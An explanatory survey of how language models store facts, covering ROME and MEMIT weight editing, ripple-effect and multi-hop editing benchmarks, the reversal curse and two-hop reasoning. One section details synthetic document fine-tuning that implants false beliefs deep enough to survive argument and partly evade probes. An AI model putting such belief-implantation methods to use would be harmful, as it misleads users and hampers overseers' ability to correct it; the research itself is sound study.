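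So the table separates the recognition of familiar phrases from computation, and most factual knowledge seems to stay in the rest of the network. We can identify exactly which rows the phrase "Eiffel Tower" fetches, which we can't do with an ordinary MLP layer. But the rows contain numbers that only this network can use, unlike the readable documents that some systems fetch to answer questions. Different phrases can also share a row, because the formula sometimes gives them the same number. And since the name alone determines which rows are fetched, overwriting them to make the network place the tower in Rome could disturb other facts about it, as overwriting a neuron's value could.

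### Memorised sequences have no truth value

Peng and colleagues chose random sequences because a model can reproduce them only from memory, which keeps other abilities from affecting the measurement. But a random sequence states no fact, so no evidence could count against it and nothing follows from it. By contrast, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" could turn out to be false, and if it is true, the tower is in France. A network may still store that sentence as a mere string, as OLMo-2 did with the passages it could recite.

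Storing items separately from the rest of a system doesn't make them declarative. Many chess programs keep a file of opening moves separate from the code that searches for good moves. If each entry only pairs a position with a reply, the file is a list of instructions of the form "in this position, play this move". The entries would be declarative if a general process could also use them for something else, such as explaining which openings lose a pawn.

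The facts that Peng and colleagues taught to Qwen can be true or false, but the test used each question in the form the model had learned. A model that had only picked up the habit of giving a certain answer to a certain question would have scored just as well. The 92.2% for the MLP therefore measures how many answers the model could repeat, and does not show whether it could use any of them in a question it had not practised.

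## Changing one fact in a trained network

McCarthy wanted users to be able to correct a program just by making statements to it. A user can correct a language model in a similar way by typing the correction into its context, but the correction lasts only as long as the context does. Model editing aims to make a lasting correction by changing the weights to alter one chosen fact and leave the rest as they were. The best-known method is rank-one model editing, or ROME, which Meng and colleagues designed after their causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers.

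### The ROME edit

ROME changes only W, the second weight table of a single MLP layer. The method treats W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key *k* is the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower". The layer's current output is the product W*k*, which favours "Paris". The editor picks a new output *v* that favours "Rome". The new weights W′ must satisfy W′*k* = *v*.

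Many tables would satisfy this equation, so ROME looks for the one that disturbs the layer's other associations least. Let the columns of K be all the keys the layer has learned and the columns of V the values that go with them. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best fit, meaning that it minimises the total squared difference between WK and V. The edit then follows in four steps:

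1. The best fit satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns. Writing C for KKᵀ, this is WC = VKᵀ.
2. If the new weights must also satisfy W′*k* = *v*, the best fit under that condition satisfies W′C = VKᵀ + Λ*k*ᵀ, where Λ is a list of numbers still to be found.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λ*k*ᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹, the table that undoes multiplication by C, gives W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ.
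4. Putting this into W′*k* = *v* gives Λ = (*v* − W*k*) / ((C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

The whole edit is therefore

W′ = W + (*v* − W*k*)(C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The term (*v* − W*k*) is the correction, the difference between the output we want and the layer's current output. The row (C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ determines how much of that correction each input receives. The denominator is a number that scales the edit so that *k* receives the full correction. Every row of the change is a multiple of (C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, so the change has rank one. Nobody has a list of the keys that a layer learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the layer's activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

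A layer with two neurons shows how changing one fact affects others. It turns each key, a pair of numbers, into a score for "Paris" and a score for "Rome". The "Paris" score is 4 times the sum of the key's two numbers, and the "Rome" score is always 0. Let C be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so that C⁻¹*k* is *k*. The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0), and we want to change its scores from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The correction is (−4, 4). For any other key, the edit multiplies this correction by the key's first number and adds the result to its scores.

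| Subject | Key | Scores before (Paris, Rome) | Share of the correction | Scores after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 4, 0 | 1 | 0, 4 |
| Louvre | (0, 1) | 4, 0 | 0 | 4, 0 |
| Arc de Triomphe | (0.8, 0.6) | 5.6, 0 | 0.8 | 2.4, 3.2 |

The Louvre's key is at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's, so the edit doesn't change the Louvre's stored location. The Arc de Triomphe's key is similar to the tower's, so the edit unintentionally changes its location to Rome as well.

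In a real layer, C reduces this kind of damage by steering the edit away from neurons that many texts use. Suppose *k* is (1, 1) and C is diagonal, with 9 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, because the first is active in many kinds of text. Then C⁻¹*k* is (1/9, 1). The key (1, 0) now receives a tenth of the correction and (0, 1) receives nine-tenths. If C were the identity, each would receive half.

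The activations at "Tower" vary a little with the words before the name, so ROME averages them over 50 short random openings to get the key. To find the new output, *v*, an optimiser searches for one that, when inserted at "Tower", makes the network continue a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". The search also penalises any change in how the network continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the network still describes it as a tower. The network's weights change only afterwards, when the editor applies the formula.

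Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 edits that each replace a true fact with a false one. They counted an edit as successful if the network then gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. They also tested paraphrased prompts, and prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer should still hold. The table shows their results for GPT-2 XL.

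| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred for paraphrases | True answer preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Changing Dai's knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the fact but also changed many facts about similar subjects. ROME changed it almost as reliably for paraphrases as for the original wording, and the score on similar subjects fell by under three percentage points. The scoring is lenient because it only compares the probabilities of two answers, but the edits also affected the text the model generated freely. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine". This claim fits the new fact, but nothing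 in the edit supports it. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible new facts that are probably false.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also reports that an edit works in only one direction. Changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. In a store of logical sentences, a single entry would cover both.

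### Thousands of edits

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME to many facts with a method called MEMIT. ROME requires an exact fit for a single new key. MEMIT minimises the total squared error over the old and new associations together, with a setting that controls how heavily the old ones count. It also spreads the change over several MLP layers, from the third to the eighth in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. It edits these layers in order, giving each an equal share of the change still needed, and recomputes the activations each time because editing one layer alters the input to the next.

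After 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, GPT-J preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the edited statements and 88.6% of their paraphrases. It preferred the true answer for similar subjects 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits. Applying ROME once for each fact instead left all three measures at about 50%. ROME worked well up to ten edits but had begun to degrade by 32.

Someone maintaining a model would have to apply corrections one after another over months or years. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) imitates this by giving GPT-J a sequence of single edits, 2,000 in MEMIT's case. The score on neighbouring facts declined continuously under both ROME and MEMIT. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT, although its new edits succeeded slightly more often. Because keys overlap, small disturbances would be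 expected to build up in this way. In a database, a correction leaves the other entries unchanged, however many corrections came before it.

### Where a network recalls a fact and where an editor can change it

ROME worked best on average at the middle layers, the same layers identified by causal tracing, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had understood where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this match held for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J got right, traced each one, and then tried to change it with ROME at nine layers. If tracing finds the place to edit, a fact traced to layer 17 should be easier to change at layer 17 than a fact traced to layer 5.

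"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) found that edits did not work better at the layers where causal tracing located a fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but editing those layers still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

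These percentages need care because Hase and colleagues found that ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time, on their scale, at every layer except the last. Much of the variation presumably lies between the last layer and the others, leaving tracing little to explain. But they got similar results with other editing methods, with GPT-2 XL, when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never improved the prediction by more than 3.2 percentage points.

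Hase and colleagues hypothesize that an edit at one layer can outweigh what other layers add, writing that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose that layers 15 to 19 each add 1 to the score for "Paris" at the token "Tower". An edit at layer 6 that adds 7 to the score for "Rome" makes "Rome" outscore "Paris" by 7 to 5, even though the later layers still add to "Paris" exactly as before. Causal tracing shows which activations normally carry the answer, but editing requires knowing where a change would control it.

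This supports the earlier doubt that the edits Budding cites reveal where the original fact was stored. A working edit does show that a network can take on one new association without losing most of the others, which is part of separability. But if an edit overrides the old fact and leaves it in the weights, a question that reaches the fact by another route may still get the old answer.

### Whether the consequences change too

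If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy. Roi Cohen, Mor Geva and colleagues called such further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), and built a test set for them, RippleEdits. It has six kinds of test, which *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists:

- **Logical generalisation.** Some relations have logical properties of their own. If an edit makes Anna the sister of Ben, Ben must become a sibling of Anna.
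- **Compositionality I.** The new fact combines with what the model knows about the new answer. The tower's country should become Italy.
- **Compositionality II.** Another fact leads to the edited subject. The landmark that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair should now be in Rome.
- **Subject aliasing.** The edit should hold for other names, such as "La Dame de Fer".
- **Preservation.** Where a question has several right answers, adding one should not remove the rest. If Ben gains a sister, he keeps his brothers.
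- **Relation specificity.** The tower's other properties, such as its material, should stay as they were.

A simple in-context method, which gives the model the new fact in its input without changing the weights, did best on these tests. The prominent editing methods often failed to make consistent changes. *RIPPLECOT* reports that results were worst on the two composition tests, while *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the most challenging category.

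In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact also changes a model's answers to questions that combine it with other facts. They took chains of two to four facts from the public database Wikidata, such as "WALL-E's creator is Andrew Stanton, Stanton's employer is Pixar, and Pixar's headquarters are in Emeryville". They kept only the chains for which GPT-J could recall every link, and had ChatGPT write three questions about each, such as "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" They then edited one or more links and checked whether the model's final answer changed accordingly. A chain passed if the model answered at least one of its three questions correctly.

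| GPT-J after | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every link recalled | Multi-step questions right | Right when the model writes out its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The edited models could nearly always recall the new fact and each of the other facts in the chain, but they could hardly ever combine them to answer a multi-step question. They did even worse on real-world changes. Zhong and colleagues compared Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 and built 1,868 questions on facts that had changed, such as the British prime minister. ROME and MEMIT both inserted these facts with 100% success, but the models then answered only 0.3% of the multi-step questions, compared with 34.3% before editing. Zhong and colleagues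 concluded that the methods hard-code new facts into the weights without integrating them.

Even the unedited model got most multi-step questions wrong, so editing accounts for only part of the weakness. The formula helps explain the further drop after editing, because ROME attaches the correction to the activations at the end of the subject's name. A question about "the landmark that Gustave Eiffel's company built" never names the tower, so the network has to identify it partway through the computation, possibly after the edited layer has run. If so, the key *k* never reaches the edited weights. When the model writes out its reasoning, it puts the tower's name into its own context, which would explain why this raised ROME's score from 7.4% to 19.9%. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 two-step questions that use the edited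 fact first from 359 that use it second, and tests redundant edits and edits at different layers.

Zhong and colleagues also proposed an alternative, MeLLo, which leaves the weights alone and stores each correction as an English sentence in an outside memory. The model splits a question into smaller ones and answers each from its weights. For each smaller question, a search program fetches the closest stored sentence, and the model revises its answer if the sentence contradicts it. GPT-J with MeLLo correctly answered 38.9% of the questions about invented changes and 85.9% of those about real ones. With MEMIT and written-out reasoning, it answered 11.8% and 4.8% correctly.

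MeLLo is a declarative system, and like older ones it works only if its search finds every relevant sentence. McCarthy had the same worry about how his program would choose its premises. When MeLLo's memory held the edits for 3,000 chains instead of one, its score fell from 38.9% to 14.2%.

### What ought to change

These tests work only if somebody knows the right answers after an edit, which is doubtful for many edits. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024) raises this concern. It observes that researchers have treated editing as a case of belief revision, the problem in philosophy of how a rational person should adjust their beliefs to new information. It lists twelve open problems, which concern how to define the task, how to build tests, and whether language models have editable beliefs at all. One is that we want to be able to make any edit, but some edits have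 many unknown consequences. Another is that many of the claims researchers edit, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are too imprecise to have definite implications.

The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" doesn't determine which other facts should change with it. If the tower was built in Rome, the 1889 World's Fair in Paris had some other centrepiece. If it was moved there last year, the history stands and the maps are out of date. One edit in *MQuAKE* made James Watt the creator of WALL-E and, together with a second edit, required the answer that WALL-E's creator worked for an organisation based in Beijing. But a sensible person told that James Watt created WALL-E would probably suppose that a film-maker has the same name as the engineer. A model that failed this question might therefore have reasoned badly, or it might have drawn a more sensible conclusion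 than the one the test required.

Databases of statements had the same problem in the 1970s. If a user changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, the prover can immediately derive that the tower is in Italy. But other statements, such as one that puts the tower beside the Seine, remain and conflict with the correction. Logic can reveal the conflict but can't determine which statement to remove. In Planner, the old conclusion that the tower was in France also remained if an antecedent theorem had stored it. Some programs of the later 1970s recorded which statements supported each conclusion, so that they could withdraw a conclusion when it lost its support. They still needed a policy for choosing among supporting statements that conflicted.

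The objection applies to revising knowledge in any form, and it weakens the tests more for some edits than for others. It is a good reason to distrust a score on WALL-E and James Watt, but not the result on real changes, because once we know who the British prime minister is, there is little doubt about who is married to them.

### Training on documents from an imagined world

Another approach is to describe the imagined world in enough detail that the consequences are no longer open, and then train the model on texts written as if that world were real. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method, synthetic document fine-tuning, with two others. It works as follows:

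1. A description of several paragraphs, which they call a universe context, sets out the false fact with supporting background and implications. For the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it can settle whether the Earth's year is still the same length.
2. A language model invents types of document, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, then ideas for each type, then the documents themselves, which it criticises and revises.
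3. The researchers fine-tune the model with LoRA on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the ordinary pages, and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model brings up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

For comparison, they wrote twenty persuasive prompts for each fact and used the one that worked best. They also broke each description into single-sentence edits and applied these with AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME and MEMIT. Most of the tests covered 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights.

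Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways. *Generality* is whether the model uses an implanted claim in tasks that only indirectly involve it. A model trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. *Robustness* is whether the model keeps to the claim when it is challenged. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. *Internal representation* is whether probes respond to the implanted claim as they do to true ones. Another language model judged the behavioural tests and set aside ambiguous answers.

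Of these methods, AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without making the rest consistent. Prompting did well on generality, but the prompted models often stopped asserting the fact when challenged. Training on synthetic documents did well on both generality and resistance to challenge, even though the oven-programming task looks nothing like the training documents. The variety of the documents mattered a great deal, and training on paraphrases of the description generalised less well. These tests are the closest here to realistic conditions for editing, since the tasks were open-ended and the model had to determine when the fact was relevant.

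In a separate experiment, letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference. In one transcript, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice but still answered 450°F.

How deeply a fact took hold depended on how plausible it was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Outcome with synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up, and the strictest probe could not tell any of these from true facts |
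| Recent event that the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up, and three out of five passed the strictest probe |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held up in behaviour, but the strictest probe detected it |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile, and the strictest probe detected it |

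In the strictest probing test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and searched its activations for any direction that separated false claims from true ones on a topic the probe had not seen. They point out that detecting the false facts this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them, because the synthetic documents contain more expressions of surprise than ordinary text and the probe may have picked up on that. The gravity model's behaviour is clearer evidence of a divided state. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but then correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

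We would expect this resistance if facts have consequences in the weights. A model's training data contains very little that conflicts with a false claim about a golfer, and a great deal that conflicts with a false law of gravity. The results for plausible events are weaker evidence. The researchers chose surprising events from after the model's training data ends, and the false versions said that these events hadn't happened, so even the unedited model's answers often agreed with the false versions.

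### How close this comes to telling

With ROME or MEMIT, a user needs to supply only a subject, a relation and a new answer, and software can do the rest. But the software needs access to the weights, a choice of layers and statistics about the layer's usual inputs, so the process is only superficially like telling the network a fact. The result is like the earlier subroutine with several copies of one fact. The edit changes the copy that answers a direct question, but other routes to the fact may not use that copy.

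Training on synthetic documents requires no knowledge of how the network works inside, and its effects reach much further, but the trainer has to write out many of the consequences beforehand. A person who hears that an oven should be at 450°F can adjust a recipe without reading 40,000 documents, so the process is more like schooling than like telling someone a fact. Still, the model can go beyond the documents, as it did in the bakery estimates. This is the best evidence so far that something in its weights can serve purposes that training did not cover.

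Robustness is also a strange requirement for a system that people want to correct. In Slocum and colleagues' debates, the opponent argued correctly against the model's false belief. A model that still says to bake cakes at 450°F after four rounds of good arguments holds its belief deeply, but it is hard to correct. If telling a model something were enough to change its knowledge, the next correction would work as easily as the last.

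A statement in the context fits McCarthy's description best, since anyone can write it and the model can combine it with what it already knows. But it isn't permanent, and the model may set it aside when someone argues against it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to make such statements more effective. It fine-tuned a model on 200 to 500 synthetic documents for each of many facts, stating the fact before every document so that the model would learn to treat a statement in that position as true. Facts stated there then had a stronger effect than they had on the original model. The model still abandoned them more easily in a long argument than facts learned through ordinary synthetic-document training, which used 10,000 documents for a single fact.

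## Using one learned fact in many ways

When an edited model fails to draw the consequences of a new fact, the editing method may be at fault, so facts learned through training are a fairer test of whether a model can reuse what it knows. McCarthy promised that his advice taker would have the immediate consequences of whatever a user told it. He didn't define "immediate", but the word should at least cover answering a question in reverse, checking whether a remembered date falls in an even month, and combining two facts that share a name. A logical database can do all of this with facts entered for other purposes.

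### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned language models on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, and trained on 30 paraphrases of each that kept the same order. They then asked questions in both directions, in wordings that were not in the training data. The largest model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

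| Order in training | Correct when the question follows that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. The model could have learned something and still scored zero, so the researchers also checked the probabilities it assigned to names. Given a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Results did not improve with other model sizes or families, a much larger dataset, or extra facts about other people in both orders, from which the model might have learned the pattern.

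"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. When given a parent it had named and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its fine-tuning may have taught it to withhold details about private people. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such fine-tuning, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

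A logical database would store the celebrity fact as one line:

```
Mother(MaryLeePfeiffer, TomCruise)
```

The prover matches a query against the same line whichever slot the query leaves open. "Daphne Barrington is the director" states an identity. Identity is symmetric, so a prover can substitute either side for the other. The failure is possible only if the system stores a one-way instruction such as "if x is TOM-CRUISE, answer MARY-LEE-PFEIFFER". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two sides of a sentence does not always give a valid inverse. For example, "A cat is an animal" doesn't imply that every animal is a cat. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions that each fit one person.

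### Why the order matters

Berglund and colleagues sketched an explanation. A model that trains on "A is B" learns to predict B after reading A, so the update may add information about B to what the network computes at A. The update doesn't train the model to predict A from B, so what the network computes at B can stay the same. This fits the earlier finding that MLP layers add a subject's properties at the last token of its name.

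Later experiments support this account. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) trained models on controlled sets of facts and concluded that they had learned that one relation is the inverse of another, and that the order of the training text caused their failures. When the training data contained both orders, the models did almost equally well in both directions. The training method also matters. On one reversal test in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80%, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored zero.

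Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attributed this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to appear very often and most to appear rarely, which leaves many facts stated in only one order. They trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words reversed but names intact, and this greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

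A model that has learned a fact in both directions may have stored it once, in a form it can use either way, or stored it twice. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that hide words in a sentence and make the model restore them. These methods enabled the model to answer reversed questions only if the training made it predict the entity that those questions ask for. They found little evidence of a single representation that served both directions, and their probes were consistent with two separate entries. In that respect, the repaired network resembles the tower subroutine with a second copy of the fact, where a later correction to one copy could miss the other.

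The celebrity scores come from 2023 models, so they don't show how often today's leading models fail. Berglund and colleagues expected large, varied training data to mask the problem, because useful facts will often appear in both orders. A newer model could therefore get every celebrity question right even if it still learned each direction separately. Controlled experiments, in which researchers choose the order of every fact, are more informative, and work from 2026 still reproduces the failure in them.

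### When a memorised sentence becomes a usable fact

Even in the forward direction, memorising a sentence doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small transformers from scratch on short biographies of everyone, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

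When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, the models answered 96.6% correctly. With varied wording but a fixed sentence order, they answered 41% correctly.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict a person's employer from the network's activations at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had learned something closer to "someone born on this date, in this city, with this degree, works at Meta" than a direct link between the person and the employer.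 A question that gives only the name doesn't supply those clues. With five varied biographies per person, the probe was almost always right as soon as the model had read the name.

So the way the training text presented the facts alone determined whether the models learned them as a habit of completing one text or tied them to the person's name. When only some of the people had varied biographies, the models also became much better at answering questions about those who had just one.

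The timing of the questions mattered too. Models trained on biographies and questions together, instead of one after the other, answered 86.6% of the test questions even with a single biography per person. If a model can only recite a fact, later fine-tuning seems unable to make that fact usable, at least at the scale of these experiments.

### Working with a recalled fact

In Part 3.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether models that could state nearly every person's birth date and major could also perform simple operations on those facts. They gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" number, such as 28 for communications and 99 for music, so that the models could compare majors. They trained the models on answers for 50,000 people and tested them on the other 50,000. In one condition the models answered immediately, and in the other they first wrote down the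 relevant facts.

| Question | Score from guessing | Answering at once | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was she born in a later month than another person? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the remainder when her major's number is divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is her major luckier than another person's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
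| How much luckier is it? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

In the first row, the model needed 10,000 people to reach 76%, though a system that could read off the month would need only twelve examples to sort months into odd and even. The model therefore learned the task person by person instead of applying one rule to a fact it already had. Practice with written-out facts hardly helped when the model then had to answer without writing the fact out. Even in plain retrieval, a model that could give a full birth date often failed when asked only for the year, which came last in the training text.

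The models did worst on inverse search, in which a question gives someone's details and asks for the name. Accuracy stayed near zero even when the question listed all six details and asked only for a first name. It rose only when the training biographies put some of the details before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that language models cannot serve as databases. Their experiments support a narrower claim, about models that predict the next token and are trained on each fact in only one order.

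GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It could give the birth dates of the people in the test 99% of the time. But when it had to say which of two people was born earlier without first writing out any reasoning, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Some of this drop may be because dates within one decade are closer together. GPT-4 could immediately tell whether the sum of two small numbers in its input was even, so it could do a step of reasoning without writing it down. It had trouble doing this with a fact it first had to recall.

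One plausible reason is that attention often extracts the requested property only in the upper layers, which leaves few layers for a comparison that uses it. If the model writes "October" first, the month is already in the input for the next pass through the network.

### Joining two facts without writing the step between

Answering who is married to the performer of "Imagine" takes two steps, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Lennon is the bridge. Models often answer each step correctly as a separate question but get the combined question wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that in many of these failures the network retrieves the bridge, but its higher layers don't use it.

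Real facts are a poor test of whether a model can combine two facts it has learned, because the training text may contain the combined answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs. For 450 of the pairs, they also included the combined question with its answer, to teach the models the task. On the other 243, the models generally gave the right city if they wrote down the spouse's name first. When they answered without writing it, they did no better than chance, although they knew both facts.

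A transformer processes its layers in order, so it can't combine two facts if the second one is stored in an earlier layer than the first. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but it made no difference. They noted that order alone couldn't have explained the results, since facts placed at random would be in the right order about half the time.

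The models did better in three other settings. They answered some combined questions correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document, and also when both were in the prompt. The most telling setting paired an invented fact with a real one. After training on the sentence "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", a model could sometimes directly give the release date of Nadia's favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the models' direct answers were right about 20% of the time, while they gave the real fact correctly about 65% of the time. The models can't have memorised the combined answers, because each depends on an invented fact.

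Balesni and colleagues suggest that a bridge between two facts has to play two roles. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" prepares the network to output "Hay", but the next step has to look up a fact about "Hay", and the form that suits one role may not suit the other. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the success with Scala. Perhaps a real name already has a form that works for both roles because it appears in both during pretraining, but they didn't test this.

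Long training can also produce the ability. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial facts for far longer than usual. According to Balesni and colleagues, the networks developed circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation) for two-hop reasoning, but these circuits failed on examples unlike those in training. The ratio of combined facts to single facts in the training data also mattered, and Balesni and colleagues had only one combined fact per bridge.

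Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced a working example in a full-sized model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To find the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin within its activations, without writing "Texas". Balesni and colleagues report that the model has both real two-hop circuits of this kind and shortcut circuits. A shortcut might link Dallas directly to Austin, since many texts mention both. A correct answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the model went through Texas.

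*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with written reasoning switched off, on questions built from chains of Wikidata facts that the models knew individually. The models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. Because the facts are real, the models may have reached some of the two-hop answers through shortcuts rather than by combining the two facts. Even so, without written reasoning, recent models often fail to use two facts together and mostly fail on longer chains.

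### The same facts in context and in weights

Berglund and colleagues noticed that a model could easily reverse "A is B" if the sentence was in its context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) systematically compared learning from context with learning from fine-tuning. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or placed the same documents in its context.

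On Berglund's invented celebrities, the model was almost always right with the documents in context and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names that had been answers during training, regardless of the question. The model also did clearly better with context than after fine-tuning on made-up syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", so all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model still did better than chance on these, perhaps because some valid syllogisms resemble simple chains of word association.

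The gap was smaller in a richer setting. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the words with nonsense. The fine-tuned model could reverse some of these facts. If the training text says that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the second fact gives the model another way to infer that eagles are birds. When only one fact about a category was available, context offered little advantage.

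The researchers also tested a procedure, an invented operation on mathematical expressions that resembles taking a derivative. For example, it turns 35 to the power x into x to the power 35. With few worked examples, the model scored higher when the examples were in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them. More examples kept improving the fine-tuned model but barely changed the score from context.

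Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from documents in context, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. This improved fine-tuning markedly, and in many cases it worked better than leaving the documents in context. The inferences added no new information, since they all followed from the documents, but training on them made them directly available. A logical system draws such inferences when asked, whereas here a model had to draw them in advance.

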